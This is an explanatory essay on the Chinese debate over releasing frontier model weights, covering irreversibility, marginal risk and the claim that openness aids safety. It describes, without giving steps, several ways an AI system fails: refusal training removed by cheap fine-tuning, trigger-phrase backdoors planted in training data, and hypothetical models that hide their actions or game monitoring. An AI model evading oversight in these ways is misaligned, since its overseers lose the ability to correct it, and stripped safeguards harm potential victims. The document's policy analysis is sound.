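# Chinese scientists' and legal scholars' positions on the risks of releasing frontier AI model weights

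## What releasing weights means, and who takes part in the Chinese debate

Chinese companies publish some of the most capable AI models that anyone can download for free. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, made the practice famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons in steps before it answers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, found that more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful models in the same way by the end of that year. These organisations give away the models' weights. Chinese scientists, companies, policy scholars and lawyers disagree about what may go wrong after a release and who should be held responsible if it does.

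### What a downloader gets

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to predict the next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training the developer feeds in enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned, such as grammar, chemistry and how to find a flaw in a program. A later stage of training adjusts them further so that the model refuses certain requests. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, a fairly small model, has about 27 billion weights, in a file that fits on an ordinary hard disk.

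Most people never handle such a file. They use a hosted service, which runs the model on the developer's computers and sends back only the answer. The developer can therefore read the question, filter the answer, close the account of someone who asks for help with a break-in, fix a weakness quickly, or take the whole model offline. This arrangement is called managed access, and all of these controls depend on the weights staying on the developer's computers.

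Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on machines of their own choosing, without the developer's involvement. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which reports an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests models), users can then strip out the safety guardrails, pass on copies and work on private systems that nobody oversees. Because the model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, a downloader can overwrite it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples in which it complies. Users of a hosted service can sometimes get past a model's refusals with clever wording, but the developer may notice and close the gap, which it cannot do for a fine-tuned copy on someone else's machine.

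Honest users want the same freedoms. A hospital or a car maker can adapt an open-weight model to its own work, keep its data on its own computers, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or switch off. A Chinese developer also cannot read what such a firm types, as Kyle Miller of Georgetown University pointed out in a Nikkei Asia report that KrASIA republished in August 2026. The largest models need racks of expensive chips, but cloud firms rent those out, and the small models run on a good desktop machine.

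Releasing a model's weights discloses less than releasing open-source software does. Source code lets a programmer see how a program works and rebuild it. Doing the same for a model would require its training data and training code as well as its weights. KrASIA noted that none of the Chinese models at the centre of the American debate, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, comes with its training data. People who download these models can run and alter them but cannot check what they were trained on, so some American officials and commentators worry about hidden backdoors. Jason Corso, an AI professor at the University of Michigan, said in the same report that a backdoor was theoretically possible but that he knew of no documented case.

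Licences also differ. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, then released R1 a month later under the MIT License, which permits nearly anything. Meinhardt and colleagues see a general drift towards such permissive terms. The terms matter a great deal to a downstream deployer with a legal department, but restrictive ones do little to prevent misuse because criminals will ignore them.

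### How close the Chinese models stand to the frontier

By the newest figures, the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, and its lag will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so Chinese models lead among open models. A model can be only a few months behind and still score much lower. On a different index from the same testing firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in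 late November against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware), which adds that tighter chip controls and defences against copying could stretch the lag to nine months. Earlier estimates from 2026 vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (Digital Watch) reports that a US government testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate of 3 per cent, but that is a difference in scores on a single leaderboard and cannot be converted into months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that general benchmarks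 always show China months behind, which fits nearly all of these figures.

The lag is probably longer for cyber attacks, where misuse is easiest to picture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The British institute's estimate in July 2026 was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On its 70 separate tasks, the older GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In simulated break-ins to whole networks, the gap was nearer seven months. The testers trusted the network result less because it rested on few scenarios. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

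Defenders have these months between the day a skill first appears in a supervised service and the day anyone can use it without supervision. The lag also bears on marginal risk. An open release some months later adds little risk if a closed service already gives the same help to anyone who asks, and more if the service refuses or monitors for abuse. A lag measured on benchmarks does not distinguish these cases. These counts also exclude the private models that laboratories hold.

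### Two words that blur in translation

*Kaiyuan* is the ordinary Chinese word for "open source", but in the AI debate it usually means open weights. KrASIA wrote that President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. An English reader who takes "open source" strictly will think Xi endorsed publishing training data and code, which the leading Chinese companies do not do. If the term is understood as *kaiyuan*, he endorsed roughly what they already do. The strict reading can also make a Chinese scholar who warns about the risks of *kaiyuan* seem to oppose open-source software, when she may only doubt that a company should put its strongest model up for download.

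*Anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", which suggest different dangers in English. For example, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025. Word for word, the name means "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network". The English version puts development second and translates *anquan* as "safety", so a foreign reader expects a body concerned with accidents and runaway machines. "Development and Security" would be an equally correct translation, and it would remind readers of the Communist Party's standing formula for balancing economic growth against national security. Two Chinese authors who write that open models carry *anquan* risks may therefore seem to agree in English but fear different things. They may mean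 that a model could slip out of human control, that hackers could use it, or that it could leak data or produce text that the state forbids.

### The four groups

The safety scientists are technical researchers who study how advanced models might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The most eminent is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, works on AI safety and reports in English on what Chinese researchers and officials are doing about it. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities and state research institutes that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that the association did not test models itself, although some of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory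 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its British counterpart tests models directly, so the two are less alike than their English names make them seem.

The companies decide which weights to release. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known for doing so, but they have no common approach. Baidu's chief executive was among the most vocal Chinese defenders of closed models until the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the change partly to competition. Alibaba has published hundreds of models but offers its larger Qwen 4 only through its own service, according to Tom's Hardware.

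Public-policy scholars treat open models as a problem of governance and international relations. They are based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where the Association also has its listed address. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a large science and engineering university with its own law school, people work on both the technical and legal sides of the subject.

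Legal scholars ask which duties a developer should owe after releasing the weights, and who should pay when a third party uses them to cause harm. Researchers at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state academy under the State Council, led one of the expert drafts of an AI law. Another draft was based at China University of Political Science and Law, one of the country's leading law schools. Much of what both groups of scholars write is in effect addressed to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which writes and enforces many of the rules for AI services offered to the public.

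These groups overlap. Yao and Xue both belong to the Association, as does Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. A professor's article may therefore be one person's opinion or a proposal with some official interest behind it, and outsiders can seldom tell which.

### How much each kind of text proves

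The debate takes place in journal articles, expert drafts of a law, conference speeches and company web pages. Of these, a journal article is usually the best evidence of what its author thinks, because it is signed, has room for reasons and objections, and can be held against the author later. It is evidence of that author's views only, not those of the university named under the title.

An expert draft is easier to misread because it looks like a bill. Chinese law professors sometimes write an entire statute, with chapters and numbered articles, and publish it as a suggestion. But a bill in China must come from a body with the right to submit one, such as the State Council. The legislature has no duty to consider a scholars' draft, and no company has to obey it. The draft shows how the scholars would like the law to read, down to the exact wording, and that they thought the proposal fit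 to publish. If several scholars wrote it, it may also contain compromises that none of them would defend alone.

Speeches are more authoritative but less detailed. When a president or minister praises open source, that is good evidence of the line officials are expected to follow, but it doesn't show whether the speaker would want a model released if it could plan an attack on a power grid. On company pages, the model file and its licence prove what the company released and on what terms. The stated reasons for the release are partly advertising. The test scores seem to be too, since a US government comparison cited by Meinhardt and colleagues found that many leading models performed differently under independent testing than in their developers' own reports.

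Signatures on general safety statements are the weakest evidence of researchers' positions on releasing weights, though they are often the most quoted. Prominent Chinese researchers signed the one-sentence 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement does not mention weights. A signatory could believe that open release makes extinction more likely, or that it makes extinction less likely because more people can study the models and find their faults, or could have no view on release.

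## The safety scientists' argument that a release cannot be undone

At least one Chinese text, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), explicitly calls the release of powerful models' weights "one-directional". A company can keep a model on its own servers and publish the weights later, but it cannot get them back once they are published. Concordia AI and the company Z.ai published the framework in November 2026 as a guide for developers who release such models. Five of its writers are from Concordia, including chief executive Brian Tse, and three are from Z.ai.

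The framework works through the stages of risk management one at a time, so its case is spread over many pages. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Some future model will have a dangerous capability, such as planning a serious cyber attack or helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. People who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards that the developer built in.
3. The developer cannot recall the copies, monitor their use or make anyone install a correction.
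4. So if somebody discovers the danger only after the release, the danger stays.

Irreversibility matters mainly because developers don't know exactly what their models can do, and they learn a good deal about a model after other people start using it. If they discover a problem late, they can patch a hosted model, but with an open one they can only warn people. Waiting therefore has value if the company learns something in the meantime, because it can still choose either to release the weights or to keep them.

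The argument that a release cannot be undone is not a case against open weights in general, since a published chemistry textbook cannot be recalled either, and few people would want to recall one. Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of open models before the risks, and repeat the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. They ask for a wider margin of safety for open models, because a capability that would be tolerable in a hosted model may be too risky in an open one.

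### Whether any model is dangerous enough

The safety scientists' claim about dangerous capability concerns future models, so they do not have to show that such a model exists today. In mid-2025 it probably did not, at least according to Chinese tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a set of frontier models in seven areas of risk and found none that crossed a "red line", its term for an unacceptable outcome. Its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), found that no model reached even the earlier warning level, the "yellow line", for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but that most reached it for persuasion and manipulation.

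Those results are old by the field's standards, and the laboratory tied some of them to the deployment conditions of the time. By August 2026 Z.ai was more cautious. It let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, citing dual-use risks (the same skill can help a defender or an attacker), according to Tse and colleagues.

Evidence from closed models supports the claim better. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe that developers of closed models have reported models close to their own critical thresholds, and that open models follow some months behind. If both trends continue, an open model will reach the same thresholds unless somebody withholds it. This inference is reasonable, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, and reaching one is a warning sign rather than a catastrophe.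 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is similarly careful, saying that some models "might enable acute forms of misuse" if developers released their weights, even with safeguards.

### How well safeguards in released weights hold

A downloaded copy of a model is protected only by the model's own training, because the filters around a hosted service do not apply to it. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this protection does not last long.

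*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted some 7,000 models from which people had openly removed the safeguards. Removing safeguards is therefore routine. The count does not show how capable these models are or how much harm anyone has done with them, and many people who download them may simply be tired of refusals.

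Ordinary refusal training was never meant to withstand tampering, so safeguards designed to resist it are a fairer test. Researchers measure this resistance in steps of further training, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Casper estimated that the best techniques for a finished model last a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a figure of several hundred for the best attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Some models have withstood thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker might run that many in minutes, for tens of dollars.

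Safeguards can also fail without anyone intending harm. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

The most hopeful results come from filtering dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it and a later user has nothing to restore. Casper reported that removing texts on biological hazards made a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods had. The studies that Tse and colleagues reviewed found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering procedure that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

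OpenAI's researchers found a version of filtering ineffective when they tested it on gpt-oss, the company's own open-weight model. Filtering seems to work when the developer can cut out a whole field of science, but not for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. It also gives no protection if the missing information reaches the model from outside while it is in use. Cyber attacks may be the hardest case, because a model that can find a flaw in order to repair it already has much of what it needs to exploit it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the two abilities. This uncertainty is awkward for Chinese developers, since security concerns apparently made Z.ai hesitate over GLM-5.3.

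The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI, which trained copies of gpt-oss for harmful purposes and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The release could therefore be fairly safe even if the safeguards failed completely, because the underlying model was not strong enough. The result covers one model and comes from the company that wanted to release it. It may not apply to larger models, because research that Tse and colleagues cite found that the difference between what a model will do with and without its safeguards grows with its size.

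Still, it is the right kind of test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published such results before release, so by their count no Chinese developer had done so. Outsiders can therefore learn how dangerous a leading Chinese model becomes without its safeguards only after its release, when, according to the argument, the release cannot be undone.

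One objection is that safeguards can be removed from closed models too. Many closed developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model for a fee, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model this way for less than 20 cents. The paper concludes that the real fault is fine-tuning itself, which restricting the distribution of weights does not fix. Tse and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the contrast between open and closed is "less clean" in practice. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's training data, close the account and delete the altered model, none of which it could do if it had published the weights. Since safeguards can be removed from both kinds of model, the argument has to rest mainly on the claim that released weights cannot be recalled.

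### Why developers cannot call the copies back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

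A developer can partly recall a released model, which the short form of the argument leaves out. It can take down its own page and ask hosting sites to remove copies, which makes the model much harder to get. The largest models also need expensive machines, so a cloud firm might notice and refuse to run one. Researchers are developing hidden marks in the weights that would let them trace an altered copy back to its source. Tse and colleagues think people can defeat such marks with some effort, but that the marks still make anonymous misuse harder. These measures all work on careless and law-abiding users but do much less to stop an attacker who kept a private copy.

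Developers can no longer monitor how a model is used once its weights are released, so they may never learn that it was used in an attack. This weakens the evidence on both sides of the debate. Few confirmed catastrophes have resulted from open weights, but developers, who are best placed to notice smaller harms, cannot see them.

If a danger is discovered after a model's weights are released, it has to be addressed outside the model. For example, software firms can repair the programs the model can attack, and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders more strictly. Tse and colleagues call a society's capacity to withstand such harm its resilience, and they argue that the decision to release should depend on it. In their view, weights that are too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable once such measures are in place.

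### Misuse

The argument about misuse also assumes that somebody wants to do harm and has the means. Suppose a model can give real help with breaking into a power company's network. Its developer trains it to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. A criminal group obtains a copy without the refusals and runs it on machines the group controls. The developer does not see the group's requests, so it cannot stop them or warn the power company, and nothing it publishes afterwards will change the group's copy.

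Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. They accept that at the frontier, the cost of chips and engineers concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. But they add that a professional team can do the difficult work once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A release reaches all four groups at once because the developer cannot restrict who gets the weights.

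The clearest harm so far has come from image generators, which are far simpler than frontier language models. According to Casper, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material online, found that offenders preferred open models for making such images because the models run offline, without moderation. This confirms the claims about safeguards and recall and shows that these problems have already mattered in practice. It offers little evidence for or against the claim about catastrophic capability, because making these images doesn't require a frontier model, and the safety scientists are mostly concerned with attacks that would be beyond the attacker without one.

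### Loss of control

The argument about loss of control depends almost entirely on the difficulty of recalling a model, because harm could occur without a criminal or anyone removing a safeguard. For example, a model might behave well in short tests but sometimes hide what it is doing and work around the people supervising it during long tasks. If the developer missed this fault, thousands of honest firms could build products on the model. The developer could withdraw a hosted model from all of them in an afternoon. With open weights, each deployer would have to hear about the fault, believe the report and accept the cost of switching the model off, and some would not.

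Tse and colleagues, who make the fullest case for irreversibility, do not apply it to loss of control. They leave that risk off their list because there is "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates" it compared with closed release, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. Their section on accidents comes close to the subject. It describes a flaw in a popular base model, such as an ability to game the monitoring of its behaviour, that spreads to many products and makes them fail together.

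It would be more consistent with the rest of the framework to include loss of control, and to say that release may leave its likelihood unchanged while making it harder to repair. There are some reasons to leave it out. Publishing the weights does not put the fault into the model, and a system that escaped human direction on its developer's own computers might be just as hard to stop. Outside researchers can also study open weights for such faults, which is central to the companies' own case for openness. But these points bear on how likely loss of control is, while irreversibility affects how severe it becomes. A faulty model is equally difficult to withdraw from thousands of firms whether the fault is an ordinary defect or a tendency to evade supervision. Little direct evidence can be expected about a danger that has yet to occur on a large scale.

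### Who in China makes the argument

Concordia AI has the strongest claim to the argument that a release cannot be undone. It published a report on responsible open-sourcing of AI models in April 2024, well before DeepSeek made Chinese open models famous, and the 2026 framework is more detailed than any comparable Chinese document found so far. The framework says that "open-weight models cannot be retroactively closed". Z.ai also signed it, and its signature counts for more than that of an organisation with no model to sell, because Z.ai earns its reputation by releasing weights. Not everyone at the company necessarily draws the same conclusion. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, has argued for opening frontier AI to everyone. A 2026 report on his case in The Next Web found "no clean empirical answer yet" as to whether open or closed models carry the larger risk.

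DeepSeek has also acknowledged part of the problem, that safeguards can be removed. Tse and colleagues cite the company's R1 paper for the points that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets past the model's refusals, and that later fine-tuning can further weaken its protections. DeepSeek does not say in either statement that it should have waited to release the model.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists, convened by Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse 2024) summarises the statements from the first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024. The participants warned that terrorists could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and that a loss of control could end in human extinction. At the second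 meeting, in Beijing, they agreed on five red lines for AI systems: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, helping to develop weapons, cyber attacks and deception. They also wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability.

That summary does not mention releasing weights. One could still build the argument from the red lines, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model that crosses one but cannot withdraw an open model. But the signatories may not have accepted that reasoning. They included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), whose company went on publishing weights.

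The individual scientists' positions are harder to determine. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Yao spoke about the growth of technical safety teams in China and Xue Lan introduced the new China AI Safety and Development Association, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works on ways to test for frontier risks and is a co-author of *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by Zhou Bowen, bases its safety work on a proposal to develop capability and safety together. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out that proposal, would require only basic testing below its yellow lines and much stricter checks above them. It bases those lines on a model's capability, regardless of who holds the weights.

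There is no known statement by Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zeng or Zhou specifically about releasing weights. They may well have made one in a Chinese lecture or interview, so the gap is poor evidence of what they think. But neither their general warnings nor the 2023 statement on extinction is evidence that they oppose open models.

Other Chinese researchers do not start from catastrophe. *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* (Zheng and Li, 2025), published in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, describes the strengths and weaknesses of open-source and closed-source approaches for innovation and for building a community of users and developers. "The Chinese safety scientists' position" on weights is therefore mostly that of one Beijing organisation and its collaborators.

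### The marginal-risk reply, with numbers

In the most serious reply to the irreversibility argument, critics accept that a release is permanent but say the relevant question is how much risk it adds. Tse and colleagues credit *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, with the point that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. Some Chinese experts reason similarly. For *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks*, Xu and Castro (2024) interviewed 19 experts from China and five from Britain between March and June 2024. The experts' main worry about open models was malicious use, but one Chinese interviewee said that for someone with the knowledge and technology to attack a model, "whether the model is open or closed does not matter".

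That remark is true of skilled attackers, but less true of unskilled people who would use a copy that somebody else has prepared.

An invented example shows what each side needs to assume. A company has finished a model and could hold back the weights for six months while it looks for dangers. Each month of waiting loses 10 units of benefit, or 60 in all. There is a 2 per cent chance that someone finds a dangerous capability in that time, and if the weights are already out, the discovery means 5,000 units of extra harm. Waiting therefore avoids an expected 100 units of harm, which is more than the 60 units of benefit lost, so the company should wait. With these numbers, any chance of discovery above 1.2 per cent justifies the delay.

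If an equally capable open model is already public, attackers can use that one, so most of the harm would happen anyway, and the extra harm from a second release falls to 1,000. Waiting then avoids a loss of only 20 and still causes a loss of 60, so release is the better choice, even though the second release is just as permanent as the first. The reply succeeds here because the permanence of a harm doesn't determine how much of it the release causes.

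The safety scientists can answer that an equally capable model is of little use to an attacker if it is already available only through a monitored service. In the example, waiting is the better choice whenever the extra harm is above 3,000, and releasing a model that merely matches a well-guarded service could easily add more harm than that. Tse and colleagues insist that evaluators judge an open model by what a capable user could get it to do after release. They also complain that most evaluations make no systematic comparison with existing tools, which leaves any claim about how much a release adds, whether a little or a lot, as a guess.

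The example also treats the benefits inconsistently. It lowers the harm when an equal open model exists but leaves the loss from waiting at 60 units, even though the public loses less by waiting for a new model if it already has an equal one. If that loss fell to 2 units a month, waiting would lose the public 12 units and prevent 20 units of harm, so the company should wait after all. Tse and colleagues treat the two sides consistently by asking developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit. A company may still lose customers by waiting, but that loss should not be counted as the public's.

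| Invented case | Extra harm if the weights are out | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No equal model available | 5,000 | 100 | 60 | Wait |
| Equal open model already public | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | Release |
| Equal model only in a monitored service | 3,500 | 70 | 60 | Wait |
| Equal open model public, and users gain little from another | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | Wait |

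The reply is also weakest for the companies most likely to use it. When a company is the first to publish a model of a given strength, no equal open model exists to lower the figure of 5,000. Chinese companies now lead among open models, so their flagship releases are often in this position. They can point to closed models that were ahead of them, but the reply then depends on how well those services are guarded.

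The calculation changes again when the risk is loss of control. A second model of equal strength adds little misuse risk because attackers already have the first. But it may have a hidden fault that the first lacks, which would expose the firms that install it to a new danger, so the extra harm may stay close to 5,000 however many equal models are public.

Tse and colleagues also answer that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable. In the example, five releases that each add 20 units of expected harm add 100 in total, as much as the single large release that the company ought to have delayed. But waiting would have meant a loss of 60 units each time, or 300 in total, so if the harms simply add up, each release was still the right decision. The buildup becomes a reason to delay if the combined harm is greater than the sum of the separate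 harms, for example because defenders can repair the damage from one new capability at a time but fall behind when several arrive together. That may well be true of cyber attacks, but Tse and colleagues offer no measurements of it.

Rivals make waiting harder to justify. Suppose that another company publishes an equal model after three months, and that the 2 per cent chance is spread evenly over the six. Waiting through the first three months saves 1 per cent of 5,000, or 50, and waiting through the last three saves 1 per cent of 1,000, or 10. The total is 60, which equals the loss from the delay. Even this result assumes that the rival would heed a warning and hold back its own model. If it would not, the company that waits bears the loss from the delay and prevents very little.

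The 2 per cent also depends on what the company does with the six months. If it trains copies of its model for harmful purposes and measures what they can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it has a fair chance of finding a danger while it can still act. It loses the 60 units and learns almost nothing if it just leaves the weights on a server.

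## The companies' argument that openness makes models safer

Companies that publish weights claim that openness itself makes a model safer, so a developer who withholds the weights gives up a safeguard. They can make this argument to the safety scientists without disputing how much risk a release adds. In *Why Open Weight?*, an undated policy page, Alibaba writes that researchers, firms and civil society can examine a model's parameters (its weights), documentation and testing tools, and that this "helps identify vulnerabilities early". It adds that customers can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that advanced AI should not belong only to "a small number of large companies".

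In statements like this, the companies combine four claims: that outsiders can inspect a model and find its flaws early, that many users repair flaws faster than one firm, that users can keep their data at home, and that openness keeps power over AI from ending up with a few firms. These claims concern different dangers and depend on different facts, so someone could accept the claim about data and reject the one about repair.

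### Whether outsiders find the flaws early

Inspection makes a model safer only if outsiders can see the flaw and someone competent looks for it and finds it before it causes serious harm.

Published weights make a model much easier to examine. A tester who has them works on a copy that stays the same. She can follow the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs, and she can train away its refusals to learn what it would do for an attacker. With only a hosted service, she can only ask questions and read the answers, and the developer may change the model between tests.

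A tester who has only the weights cannot see what the model learned from, though. Suppose someone planted pages in the training data so that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The tester might find those pages if she had the data, but with only the weights she would probably have to guess the phrase, because the model behaves normally without it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a milder, real example. It discloses that some of the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and adds that DeepSeek did not deliberately include such text in the last phase of that training. Outsiders know about the answers because DeepSeek disclosed them, but they cannot check the claim about intent without the data. A model's behaviour sometimes hints at what it was trained on. *Why Is China Giving Away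 Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) mentions that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, which suggests that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. But a user of the hosted service could have noticed this without access to the weights.

Good documentation may help inspectors as much as the weights do. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it added notes on how it had tested the model. In *GLM-5.3*, a reading of those notes, the Italian technology firm noze points out that Z.ai had adjusted the two-hour limit in one hacking test for each model's speed, so it was not two hours of real time. Z.ai had also taken the American models' scores in that test from elsewhere. A closed developer could publish equally frank notes, but it could not offer a fixed copy of the model on which anyone can repeat the test.

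Timing is a bigger problem for the companies' argument. The public can inspect the weights only after release, when the developer can no longer recall them. If someone finds a flaw a week later, that may be earlier than with a model whose weights stay secret, but the safety scientists consider it late. Z.ai responded to this problem by letting security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, a form of outside inspection that doesn't require open weights.

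Government testing doesn't require open weights either. In July 2026 the American and British AI institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Both findings are useful, but a developer could get them by letting a government institute test the model privately.

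Release does allow inspection by people the company did not choose. A company may prefer friendly testers or give testers too little time, but it cannot control who downloads a model. What outside inspectors find can also help improve the next model, even if it comes too late for the present one. The company gets much of that benefit from publishing its weaker models, so the inspection argument is not by itself a reason to publish the strongest.

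### Why a crowd cannot patch weights as it patches code

The claim about repair comes from open-source software, where it has a good deal of truth. A programmer who finds a fault can usually identify the lines that cause it and propose a small change. Other programmers review and test the change, and the project publishes a corrected version. As with model weights, nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, and those copies keep the fault until their owners update them. The arrangement still works, mainly because the person running the faulty copy is usually the one in danger and so has a reason to update it, as a bank with a vulnerable server does.

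Nearly every step of fixing a flaw is harder with model weights than with source code. A tendency to help with break-ins cannot be traced to one line, because it is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read. A developer has to train the model further on examples of better behaviour and then test whether it has changed, and the extra training may disturb something else. Other people cannot check the fix by reading it. If one group improves the model's refusals and another improves its Arabic, they have no dependable way to combine their work, whereas programmers combine separate patches every day. The most promising protection against tampering was to train the model from the beginning without dangerous material, but outsiders cannot do this because the leading Chinese companies do not publish the training data.

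A fix to an open model also has to reach the copies. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models and over 300,000 derivatives (models that other people have made from them), according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. If Alibaba corrected one of the originals, the owners of its derivatives would have to repeat their own work on the new version. By 2 September, about a week after GLM-5.3 came out, people had already published compressed copies in several formats, and noze counted almost 75,000 downloads of one set.

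The main difference from software is that the person running a flawed model may not want it fixed. A hospital whose model gives wrong drug doses will install a better version, so the comparison with software holds fairly well in that case, but someone using a model to attack other people is happy with it as it is. Disclosure also works differently. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program can tell the developer privately and publish the details once there is a patch, whereas publishing a way around a model's refusals tells attackers how to use every copy that its owner has not replaced.

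Users may not agree on what needs repairing. In a discussion titled *More refusals than 5.2* on GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page, one user praised the model but complained that its refusals irked him, and thought Z.ai should have filtered them out of the training material. Some of those refusals may well be mistakes, but users like him see the safeguard itself as the fault, and they can remove it once they have the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that giving a model a new dangerous ability takes a suitable dataset, computing power and expertise, while removing some kinds of safeguard takes less. Adding a good new safeguard probably requires all three as well, which would make it harder than removing one.

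Company founders disagree about how much outside developers improve an open model. Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek, AI model a transformative approach to global innovation* reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said in March 2025 that developers, professors and doctoral students around the world would improve such a model. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in August 2025 that publishing weights does not help to improve the base model. Yang is more credible on this point because he had just released a model's weights and had good reason to say the opposite. Zhou could still be right that outsiders produce tools and ideas that the model's maker can use in its next one. Some practitioners also doubt that openness makes models safer.

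### Keeping data at home

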